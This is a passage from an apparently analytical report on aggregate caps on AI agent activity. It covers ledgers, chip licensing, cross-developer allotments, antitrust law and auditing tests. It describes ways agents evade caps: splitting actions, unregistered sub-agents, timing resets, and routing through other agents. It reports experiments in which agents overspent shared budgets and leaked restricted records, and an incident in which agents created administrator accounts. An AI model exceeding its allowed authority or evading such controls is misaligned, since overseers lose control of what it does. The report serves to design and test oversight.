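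The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains how brokers should apply the rule. Only the broker may change a customer's limit during the day, and it should be able to show why it chose that limit. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. A broker that uses several control systems has to coordinate them. If the customer is also a broker, the limit applies to that firm as a whole, and the broker setting the limit may ask for assurances that the firm limits its own clients. A developer could likewise apply one limit to a company that builds the model into its product, and ask for assurances that the company limits its own customers.

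Some brokers still have trouble tracking their total exposure. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary by the body that supervises US brokers, reports that examiners have found firms relying on separate control systems without looking at the total. Others set unreasonable daily totals or had poor procedures for restoring limits after temporary increases. An earlier summary, FINRA's *Market Access Controls*, also reports shortcomings in monitoring total exposure. Developers should therefore make every temporary increase expire automatically.

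The comparison with brokers fails because every order goes through the broker and specifies what to trade and how much, while a developer may never see the email or payment that follows a tool call. A broker also has a reason to keep limits low, because it can lose its own money if a customer's trades go wrong, whereas a developer earns more when its customers use its model more.

#### Bank rules against splitting payments

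US banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. If a bank knows that several deposits on one day come from the same person, it must add them up, so two deposits of $6,000 count as $12,000. Splitting a transaction to avoid the report is called *structuring*, and it is a crime even if the money was obtained legally.

US law prohibits structuring, which means splitting cash transactions to avoid bank reporting requirements. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported that the Internal Revenue Service had enforced this law mainly against people whose money came from legal sources. Two years later, Congress restricted the agency's power to seize money for structuring. A developer that punished every customer whose traffic looked like splitting could make the same mistake, since an agent may divide a job into small parts for ordinary reasons. If the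 developer instead counts the parts together toward the cap, customers gain nothing by splitting, and the developer doesn't have to judge their motives.

The bank rule requires a report but doesn't limit how much a customer may deposit. Banks can also take hours or days to add up a customer's cash deposits, while agents can split a payment among 1,000 accounts within seconds, so a developer would have to link those accounts before the agents started.

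### Customers' objections

Customers could reasonably object that a shared cap lets strangers interrupt their service. They already face this risk when a model is overloaded, and per-owner guarantees and limits reduce it. But even without an attack, the pool can run out when many customers suddenly need more at once. If each of the 300 hospital groups needed to send 45,000 messages during a storm, each could send only 20,100, while nearly 2 million messages guaranteed to small customers went unused.

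In the evening, the developer could lend the unused part of each customer's guaranteed share to other customers, though customers that send their messages late would then lose protection. It could also keep a reserve for emergency services, or approve exceptions and record them. A developer that can't approve an urgent exception within minutes shouldn't impose a hard message cap on hospitals.

A cap also gives the developer more power over its customers. The developer could reserve capacity for its own products or lower the limit of a customer that competes with it. Developers already have some of this power. Anthropic's largest customers, for example, arrange their limits privately with its staff. But when the total is fixed, extra messages for one customer may leave fewer for another. The developer should publish its rules for sharing the pool, apply them to its own products and explain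 each customer's limit, as brokers must be ready to do. Customers will have little reason to trust those rules unless an outside auditor can inspect the ledger.

The objection about confidentiality is partly right. The ledger can use codes instead of customers' names, but someone still has to read the tool calls to classify them. Even totals can reveal confidential information. If a law firm's agents suddenly send ten times as many messages, an observer might guess that a large deal is close.

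The CFTC lets traders leave the positions of a company they partly own out of their total if sharing the information might break the law. They must submit a legal memorandum explaining why and can't rely on a law that serves to evade the limits. A similar exemption would protect confidential work but leave a gap in the developer's count. The developer could instead give the law firm a fixed share of the cap and let it count its own messages. An auditor would have to check the firm's count against its mail server's records, because the firm would have a reason to underreport.

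## Applying caps across developers and to freely downloadable models

A cap on one model family limits only the use recorded in that developer's ledger, so customers who reach the cap can switch to another developer's model. Suppose two developers sell similar models, and each one's customers want to send a combined 14 million messages a day. If only the first developer sets a cap of 10 million, its customers can send the other 4 million through the second developer's model, and the total stays at 28 million. The total falls to 20 million only if both developers set caps of 10 million.

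The first developer's cap still protects people against a faulty update to its own model, because customers who switch to a rival no longer use the faulty model. It doesn't prevent harms that depend only on the total across developers, such as overwhelming a government office with automated complaints. By acting alone, the developer also loses the revenue from 4 million messages a day and possibly more, since a hospital group that has to set up a second supplier may move all its work there.

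An agent can also combine models from different developers. A fraudster's agent might plan a campaign with one developer's model, write the letters with a second and send them with a third. If each developer counts only the letters its own model sends, the first two developers count none. If each counts every letter its model helped produce or send, the same letter counts against three caps. Developers could keep a shared count that records each letter once, against the cap of the model that calls the sending tool, but only the fraudster's own records would show that the other two models took part.

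### What a shared scheme needs

The developers would first need a common unit. Tokens are a poor choice because models from different developers divide text differently, and one may need ten times as many tokens as another for the same job. Computation is easier to compare, but a developer with a more efficient model gets more work out of the same allowance. Messages and payments can be counted the same way whichever model produced them, though developers often can't see whether they went through.

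Even computation needs careful definitions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists what an international body would have to decide before it could put controls on chips: which chips matter for AI, whether to exempt consumer graphics cards, what to do about clusters of chips without the controls, and what counts as a data centre. The last definition alone could create a large gap. If registration started at 1,000 chips, a company could build ten sites of 900 chips each and register none of them.

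The scheme could divide a total of 20 million messages a day by giving three developers allotments of 8, 6 and 3 million and keeping 3 million in reserve for newcomers and emergencies. The developers would not have to report every message as it happened, and the total would hold even if they never communicated during the day, as with the escrow method for machines in different data centres. Agreeing on the shares is the hard part, because allotments based on past sales favour the largest developer and an auction favours the richest. Letting developers sell unused allotments would move messages to whoever values them most without raising the total.

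Someone other than the developers should hold the account, since each of them would gain from a generous reading of its own figures. That body also needs penalties large enough to make cheating unprofitable. If a developer gains *G* by exceeding its allotment, auditors catch a fraction *d* of breaches and the fine is *F*, the fine deters only when

d × F > G.

If a breach earns $2 million and auditors catch one in five, the fine has to be more than $10 million.

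### The competition-law problem

Competitors who agree to limit how much they sell risk breaking competition law, whatever their motive. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a plain agreement between rivals to restrict output, without weighing its benefits. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly covers agreements that "limit or control production".

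A safety motive may not protect developers from antitrust law if they agree to run fewer agents. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. Prosecutors would probably cite that case against the developers. EU law exempts some agreements whose benefits reach consumers, but the developers would have to prove that theirs qualified.

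The safest solution is for a legislature to set the cap, because a company that obeys a law has not made an agreement with its rivals. Developers may lobby together for such a law. The US Defense Production Act also gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements made under government supervision for national defence, although nobody has established that it would cover a cap on AI agents. A developer can always cap its own models, but announcing that it will do so if its rivals follow is risky, because a regulator could read this as an invitation to collude.

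Reporting raises a smaller version of the problem. If developers exchanged daily usage figures, each would learn how fast its rivals were growing. An independent body could collect the figures in confidence and publish only the total, after a delay.

### Cloud companies that check who rents computing power

A cloud company can measure computation regardless of which developer's model is running, even if the customer downloaded the model. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated the readiness of 20 proposed controls on AI hardware. Ansari put cloud billing records among those that governments could use now. Providers already record chip type, hours of use, network connections and power drawn.

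Next, under *know-your-customer* rules, the provider verifies the customer's identity, ownership and purpose, as a bank does. In one proposal that Ansari describes, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. If the limit were 1 million chip-hours a month, the provider might warn at 500,000 and again at 800,000.

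A customer can avoid this limit by renting 400,000 chip-hours from each of five providers. To prevent this, the providers would have to combine their counts for each verified owner, and a provider in a country without the rule could still sell to anyone. Chips that a company owns and runs itself do not appear in any cloud company's records. Software that helps identify what rented chips are doing recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. A cap on running copies also depends on recognising ordinary use of a model, which is a different task.

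The US government has recently adopted a rule that is closer to an aggregate cap than any other measure described here. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports of advanced chips, announced in November that it would also restrict remote access to them, so that companies could not avoid the export limits by renting chips in a third country (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence to supply covered chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The unit combines a chip's maximum speed with the precision of its arithmetic.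 The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that the threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

The rule adds up capacity across data centres that share resources and workloads as a single system. It also covers computing power used to train or supply models for the restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A supplier therefore can't avoid the threshold by selling access to a model instead of access to the chips.

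But the threshold does not limit the total across unlinked data centres. A company could rent 700 H100s in each of ten such centres, 7,000 chips in all, without any centre crossing the threshold. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a partial remedy. BIS can notify a supplier that particular chips present an unacceptable risk and require a licence on that basis. Suppliers must also keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, and treat a refusal to provide the information as a warning sign.

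The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that its export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to expand its powers, apparently because it thought it needed one. Even if the rule stands, it limits access for a particular group of companies for national security reasons, and an American or European company can still run as many agents as it can afford.

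### Payment networks and platforms that identify agents

A payment network handles purchases by agents running on any developer's model, so it can count those purchases together without the developers' cooperation. In 2025 Mastercard announced Agent Pay and Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, both meant to help sellers recognise agents that buy things for people. These systems could help enforce a cap if each payment carried a code for the principal and the model family. The network could then reserve the amount against both totals before approving the payment.

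Payments that an agent makes with its owner's ordinary card would look like the owner's, though, and payments could move to another network or to bank transfers. The two card networks would also have to divide the cap between them, as would cloud companies that sell the same model. And they would need a legal reason to refuse a payment that the customer had authorised and could afford.

Email providers and social networks could limit messages in the same way. They could require agents to identify themselves with signed requests, like those described in the Internet-Drafts on agent identity, and give unidentified senders a much smaller allowance. This would catch some undeclared agents but also slow down people who send a lot of messages themselves. Each platform could enforce only its own share of the cap. These limits would help against harms that have to pass through a few large platforms,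 such as a flood of spam, but not against harms that an agent can cause on a private network.

### Metered licences on chips

A control built into the chip would apply to any model running on it, inside or outside the cloud. The most direct version is a *metered licence*, which lets a chip do a fixed amount of computation before its owner has to ask for more. Ansari describes a circuit design by the researcher James Petrie that would work roughly as follows:

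1. The chip generates a random number, which its owner sends to a licensing authority with a request for more computation.
2. The authority issues a licence that contains the number and an allowance, and signs it cryptographically.
3. A security circuit on the chip checks the signature against a key fixed in the hardware. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence.
4. The circuit subtracts from the allowance as the chip works.
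5. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops a part of the chip that it cannot work without.

A regulator could turn these licences into an aggregate cap by limiting the total it issues. If it licensed 10 million chip-hours a day, the licensed chips, wherever they were, could together do no more work than about 417,000 chips running around the clock. The licences would have to expire, or owners could save unused hours and exceed the daily total later. The regulator could stop the chips just by withholding new licences, so this is another kind of lease.

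Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use less than 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Spreading many circuits across the chip makes it harder to disable them all. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes, as Ansari describes it, a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure that would monitor all the instructions and data passing to and from the AI chip. This processor would be easier to protect physically, but a single flaw could defeat it, and nobody has measured how much it would slow the chip.

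Under another proposal, a chip whose licence had expired would run at 1 percent of its normal speed instead of stopping completely. This would be gentler on an owner who missed a renewal, but 100,000 unlicensed chips could do as much work as 1,000 licensed ones.

### Speed limits and allow-listed connections

A *speed limit* restricts how much computation a chip may do in a second. The chip would count its operations, stop when it reached the limit and resume in the next second. Someone other than the owner would have to set the limit and protect it from changes. Like a per-agent limit, a speed limit does not cap the total, because an owner can buy more chips.

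*Allow-listed connections* restrict which chips can work together. Each chip stores a list of approved chips and blocks or slows connections from any chip not on it. A connecting chip has to prove its identity with a cryptographic key. *Keep the Future Human* recommends this method to cap the size of connected clusters and thereby how fast a model runs. Ansari describes a variant in which chips in an approved group communicate at full speed but exchange less than 1 gigabyte a second with any chip outside it.

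Allow-lists would do little to limit the number of copies. If one copy of a model fits on eight chips, 1,000 sealed groups of eight can run 1,000 copies, and those copies can send spam or place orders without a fast connection between them. Allow-lists are more useful for preventing the training of a very large model, but they are becoming less effective at that too, because startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) across continents over ordinary internet connections.

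### What exists and what remains a design

| Control | Built by December 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Metered licence | H100s count their operations and can verify signed software | A meter that the owner can't alter, and an authority to issue licences |
| Speed limit | Settings that let owners slow their own chips | A limit that only an outside authority can change |
| Allow-listed connections | Fast links within a group of chips | Hardware that refuses or slows links outside the group |
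| Location check | Tracking software that covers more than 100,000 Nvidia chips | Checks that a hostile owner can't defeat |

The existing counters are a weak basis for a cap. Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, and Ansari considers them the option easiest for a dishonest owner to defeat. He cites estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop proper meters, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If the work began in December 2026, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers firmware changes and hardware added to existing chips, which could shorten the wait.

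Location checks are further along. Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify which chips they have and where they are (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). The proposed Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed his account.

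The act would locate chips without giving anyone the means to switch them off. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. Such a law could lead to metered licences, but a licence to operate would not limit how much a chip is used unless it included an allowance. On 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that Congress was still considering the chip bills and might attach them to the annual defence bill.

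### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer count or stop the copies. Anyone can run the file on their own hardware, fine-tune it and pass it on. The developer can forbid large fleets in its licence, but it would have to find and sue violators. It can therefore keep a promise to cap a model family only until it publishes the weights, and taking down the download page afterwards does not recover the copies. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, describes the risk of misuse from publishing a dangerous model as persistent and irreversible.

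Open models also limit how long a cap on a closed model can matter. According to the latest general estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from May 2026, the best open models had trailed the best closed ones since January by four months on average, or 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index. An Epoch AI estimate from October 2025 had put the lag at three months.

Suppose a developer releases a closed model on 1 January that is the first able to run a certain kind of fraud. At the average lag, an open model can do the same by about 1 May. A cap that works from the first day limits the total number of capable copies for four months, or for two if the developer needs until 1 March to set it up. Once the open model is available, the cap still limits losses from the developer's own model, but a fraudster can use the open one.

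The period may be longer for some capabilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. AISI put the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's general estimate of four months, the gap would be nearly eight months. These figures are averages over past releases, and a developer could release a leading model for download at any time.

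A gap of months can still be valuable. AISI argues that it gives defenders time to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers have similar models without safeguards. The cap on the closed model would have to leave room for that work, or defenders couldn't use the time the cap was meant to provide.

Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can help stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that criminals can change their methods within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt its defences. A ban on publishing weights would also leave users dependent on a few developers, who could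 decide how to share out a capped service.

People who download a model still need chips to run it, so an aggregate cap could still have some effect. If one server runs 50 copies, a harm that requires 20,000 copies would take 400 servers. A cloud company could notice a customer renting that many, and a payment network or email provider could limit what the copies did. Such checks can't prevent a harm that requires only 50 copies, because one privately owned server is enough. The hardware needed to run a model of a given capability also decreases over time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of the leading models within a year.

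### The law in December 2026

None of the measures in this table limits the total number of running agents, restricts what they may do together, or requires a register of them.

| Measure | Total limit | Register of running agents | Nearest provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | No | Extra duties for the largest models, and power to restrict a model |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Published safety frameworks and incident reports |
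| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | No | No | Registration of developers |
| Illinois laws on AI in hiring and therapy | No | No | Duties for particular uses |
| US rule on remote access to chips | Only a licence threshold on computing power for restricted companies | No | Checks on data centres' customers |
| White House accord of September 2026 | No | No | Internal controls and an outside auditor |
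| Chinese rules on generative AI and humanlike services | No | No | Filing of algorithms with the regulator |
| US–China agreements of 2026 | No | No | A channel for reporting incidents |

The EU has the broadest powers. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and to require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It could conceivably order a developer to limit the use of a dangerous model, but it would have to justify each order separately, and the act sets no cap on the total authority or resources of a model's copies for it to enforce. The Commission's list of systemic-risk models also includes each model only once, however many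 copies are running.

The state laws in the table concern what developers disclose or how businesses use AI. New York's register will list the companies that build the largest models, so a regulator would at least know whom to ask for usage figures. One Illinois law prohibits discriminatory uses of AI in employment, and the other restricts its use in therapy. Illinois may adopt other duties for frontier developers, so companies operating there should check for later acts.

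The Associated Press described the White House accord as a promise by leading technology companies to police themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, but nobody can enforce it in court. Its outside auditors could help check compliance with a cap if the companies let them inspect usage, but no cap exists yet. According to The Next Web, an earlier voluntary White House framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but leaves out open ones.

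China requires companies to file their algorithms if they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In July 2026 it also introduced rules for services that imitate human companions. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom humanlike agents before the rules took effect. Rules like these can remove a whole type of agent from the market, but they do not count or limit the agents that remain.

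China and the United States have also begun to talk. In September they agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for incidents, according to official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the November summit that he also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models. The two presidents then agreed to always involve humans in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). President Trump also announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain or when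 negotiations would take place.

### Could countries verify an international limit?

Supporters of an international limit argue that countries face the same problem as the two developers with 14 million messages each. A country that restrains its own companies loses business and perhaps military strength to a rival, so each will accept a limit only if the other does. Aguirre proposes worldwide limits on computation and argues that inspectors could check compliance through a handful of large companies, collecting usage data from the hardware without seeing the models or the users' data.

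The physical supply chain makes this more plausible than it would be for software. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres. An international body could verify a limit on computing power in five steps:

1. It records each advanced chip when the chip leaves the factory and tracks every sale until its destruction.
2. It checks where the chips are by timing their replies to trusted servers. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away.
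3. Inspectors visit the declared data centres and compare the chips there with the record.
4. Analysts use electricity data and satellite or infrared images to look for undeclared centres.
5. Once tamper-resistant meters exist, the body adds up the computation that the chips perform.

Governments could do much of this with existing technology. Ansari rates inspections and rough power monitoring as ready for use. He cites Brass and Aarne's estimate that a location network would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Some countries are beginning to collect the necessary data. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Ansari argues that controls that can be broken may still be enough if tampering leaves evidence, as with nuclear inspections, because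 a country that gets caught faces consequences.

Sceptics reply that inspectors would catch only large violations. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw about 70 megawatts for the chips alone, which is hard to conceal, but a cluster of 1,000 would draw 0.7 megawatts, no more than a large office building. Inspectors also can't tell AI from climate simulation or other heavy computing from power data alone, and Ansari found no study of how often such data would lead to false alarms. A small error in the chip record would matter too, since losing track of 1 percent of 10 million chips would leave 100,000 missing.

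Like Aguirre's limits on computation, a limit on chips would need regular reductions as software improved. Every reduction would require a new negotiation.

The political objection may be harder to overcome than the technical ones. A government that could withhold licences for another country's chips could shut down its hospitals and banks as well as its AI laboratories. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from a majority of governments in a defined group, but nobody has designed the procedure in detail. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed even the November rule on renting chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In the same week, Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. Trump has pointed out that China makes its own chips, and an agreement that relies on American designs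 could cover less as China makes more of them.

Both sides' arguments favour starting with what inspectors can already count. Two governments could declare how many advanced chips are in their largest data centres and let inspectors check a sample. This would put a loose upper bound on how many agents each could run there, but the inspectors could not verify a limit on messages, payments or copies of a particular model. Ansari warns against waiting for better meters, because more countries may be able to make advanced chips by the time they are ready.

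## Testing whether a cap limits power or only activity

To find out whether an aggregate cap works, an auditor has to try to break it. The tests in this table use harmless agents, a copy of the real ledger and dummy payment accounts. Someone outside the team that built the cap should run them.

| Test | What the auditor does | Pass mark | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Submits an action too large for the remaining budget, then the same action in 10, 100 and 1,000 pieces | The pieces that go through never use more than the remaining budget | The ledger refuses the whole action but allows all the pieces |
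| Many agents at once | Leaves $100 in the budget and has 50 agents each request $30 at the same moment | Exactly three requests go through | Four or more go through, or none |
| Budget reset | Uses up a daily budget just before the reset and tries again just after it | Spending in any 24 hours stays within one day's budget | Two full budgets go out within minutes, though each day's report looks normal |
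| Unregistered sub-agent | Has a registered agent start another agent without a record | The new agent completes no external action, and its attempt raises an alert | The new agent acts, and the ledger charges nobody |
| Receipts | Compares the ledger with records from banks, email providers and other platforms | Every receipt matches one ledger entry and is no larger than the amount reserved | A bank shows a payment that the ledger doesn't |

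### Making the tests hard enough

People also split purchases to stay under spending limits. For example, someone who can spend up to $3,000 per purchase could buy $5,000 of office equipment on two invoices of $2,500. An audit of payment cards with that limit at the US Internal Revenue Service found 843 potential split purchases, according to Nextgov's *Old tricks for abusing purchase cards apparently still in use, audit finds* (2011).

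An agent can also spread an action over several sessions, pass parts of it to other agents or related companies, or give the parts different labels. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proves that none of these methods lowers an insurance charge if the insurer adds up everything under verified common control. The auditor should try them all, because a real ledger may not show the common control that the proof assumes.

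The auditor must also decide beforehand which pieces belong together. Insurers have not settled this question for AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) explains that insurers' usual tests for whether several acts count as one loss, such as closeness in time and place, work poorly for digital harms.

An organisation with many agents can pass the test only if software enforces the cap, because agents may ignore a written policy. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) simulated a customer who contacted five service agents in turn over a quarter. Each agent could approve up to $20 alone, and company policy limited the customer's total compensation to $40. Ten models each ran the task six times.

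Total payments exceeded the $40 cap in 48 of the 60 runs. In 47 of those, several agents made payments that were individually permitted but together went over the cap. In about two thirds of the 48 runs, the agent that broke the cap could already see what the others had paid, and only one acknowledged the cap. After a repair to the workflow, the total stayed within $40 in all 20 new runs, but these used only one model, and the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

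Two features of this experiment are worth copying. Ma and colleagues counted violations from the payment records rather than the agents' reports, and they varied the pressure on agents to meet performance targets. Permitted payments together broke the cap in 21 of 30 runs under weaker pressure and 26 of 30 under stronger pressure, so a test without deadlines or targets may be too easy.

Those agents acted one after another. When agents act at the same time, even careful ones can overspend. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents can't protect a shared budget by checking only their own spending.

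To expose this fault, the auditor has to test with a budget small enough for the agents to exceed. Khan's three agents spent 69 units, which exceeded budgets of 50 and 60 units but not budgets of 69 and 100. An auditor who tested the same faulty software with a budget of 100 units would have passed it.

In the reset test, some actions should begin before the reset and end after it. If an agent reserves $40,000 at 11:58 p.m. and the payment goes through at 12:03 a.m., a ledger that clears its reservations at midnight might not count the payment on either day. The auditor should also test spending spread over weeks, because agents in a simulation got most of a campaign past a ledger by waiting for each reset.

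Registered sub-agents need testing as well, because the ledger may divide a budget incorrectly. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that subtracts a sub-agent's budget from its parent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $100 could give a sub-agent minus $50 and end up with $150. It also let runs continue after their dollar budget reached zero. The developers fixed both faults. An auditor should try negative, missing and unlimited amounts and check that the parent's and sub-agent's budgets still add up to the parent's original budget.

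A sub-agent without its own access may persuade another agent to act for it. In a second experiment by Ma and colleagues, one agent passed users' questions to a specialist agent that could read restricted records. Unauthorised users received restricted information in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist could have asked what the user had permission to see, but it never did. A search for planted text in the answers found only 32 of the 70 leaks, because agents often paraphrased. When the software passed on each user's permissions with the question, no restricted information leaked in 20 new runs.

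The comparison with receipts matters most, because it can reveal spending that never reached the ledger. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives a condition that the auditor can check for each payment instruction *j*:

a_j ≤ u_j ≤ r_j.

Here *a_j* is what the provider charged, *u_j* is the limit written into the instruction, and *r_j* is the amount the ledger reserved. If this holds for every instruction, and every charge comes from one, total charges can't exceed total reservations. The guarantee fails if anyone can use the payment credentials without going through the ledger, and a payment with no ledger entry is a sign of this.

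The receipts should come directly from the bank or platform. Khan's software relied on the costs that AI providers reported after each call and did not check them against the providers' bills. Those reports may also omit the final cost of a cancelled request. The US Government Accountability Office's *Purchase Card Audit Guide* describes a similar exercise for payment cards, in which auditors obtain the transactions in coordination with the bank, test a statistical sample and search the data for suspicious patterns.

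If a receipt is missing, the auditor should report the payment as unresolved. GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* found little evidence of fraud in small purchases but warned that incomplete documents could let fraud go undetected.

### Harms that a working cap can miss

A cap can pass all five tests and still fail to limit *power*, meaning what the agents can bring about, directly or through others. The tests show only that the total in the ledger stays below its limit, and the ledger may omit things that give the agents power.

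A cap that limits only activity may still allow a single action with a very large effect, such as changing a setting that raises every employee's payment limit. Even a ledger that weights each action by its expected loss works only if someone has foreseen the danger.

An agent's past activity is a poor guide to this risk. Nagaraj and Lee point out that an attack can turn authority an agent has never used into real exposure while also making human review less effective. A shared budget limits how much money agents can spend, but it does not stop an agent from using its authority to change a supplier's bank details for the first time. The auditor should therefore list the worst result of using each permission once. If the organisation could not survive that result, it should remove the permission or require human approval for each use.

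A spending cap also doesn't count what agents gain. Suppose a fleet spends its full allowance of $10,000 a day on advertising and brings in $15,000 a day, which customers pay into an account outside the ledger. After 30 days, the ledger shows $300,000 of permitted spending, while the other account holds $450,000 that the agents can spend without it counting towards the cap. Agents can also gain access without paying for it, as the agents in OpenAI's July incident did when they created administrator accounts. To detect such gains, the organisation has to record the accounts, credentials and money its agents acquire, because the receipts test won't find an account that nobody knows to check.

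### Influence over people

An agent can also persuade people to use their own authority. If it convinces a finance director to sign a $5 million contract, its ledger may show only a dozen emails. The best evidence of how persuasive AI can be comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The study was first released in June 2026 and has since been revised.

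In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, received pay for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

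| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced, in percentage points | AI's lead over them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. At that rate, 1,000 conversations with the AI would raise an extra £213. A ledger of the AI's own payments would record none of it, because the donors spent their own money.

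Counting messages would not have measured the AI's influence either. In one version of the experiment, the researchers limited the AI to roughly the speed and message length of a human debater. Its conversations had about as many exchanges as before (6.4 instead of 6.5), but it shifted opinions by 4.2 points less and did no better than the coached debaters. It wrote 55 words per message instead of 294, and made 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

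A cap on tokens might therefore reduce the AI's influence somewhat, but it would have to be strict. The AI wrote only about 1,900 words in an unrestricted conversation. The hospital example's cap of 10 million messages a day would still let agents hold about 1.5 million such conversations daily.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. No effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, with at most £1 at stake. The study shows that AI can influence people without spending money, but not that it could persuade a finance director to sign a $5 million contract.

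Even a short-lived effect could matter if a person has to decide something immediately, such as whether to grant an agent an exception to its cap. The organisation can reduce this risk by requiring approval from a second person who has not talked to the agent and checks the facts independently.

### What a cap can still achieve

A cap can be useful without preventing every harm. Its defenders can make three claims, based on different kinds of evidence.

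The claim that a cap slows accumulation rests on arithmetic. A fleet capped at $100,000 a day needs at least 60 days to spend $6 million. The delay is certain for anything the ledger counts correctly, but it helps only if someone uses it to find and fix the problem.

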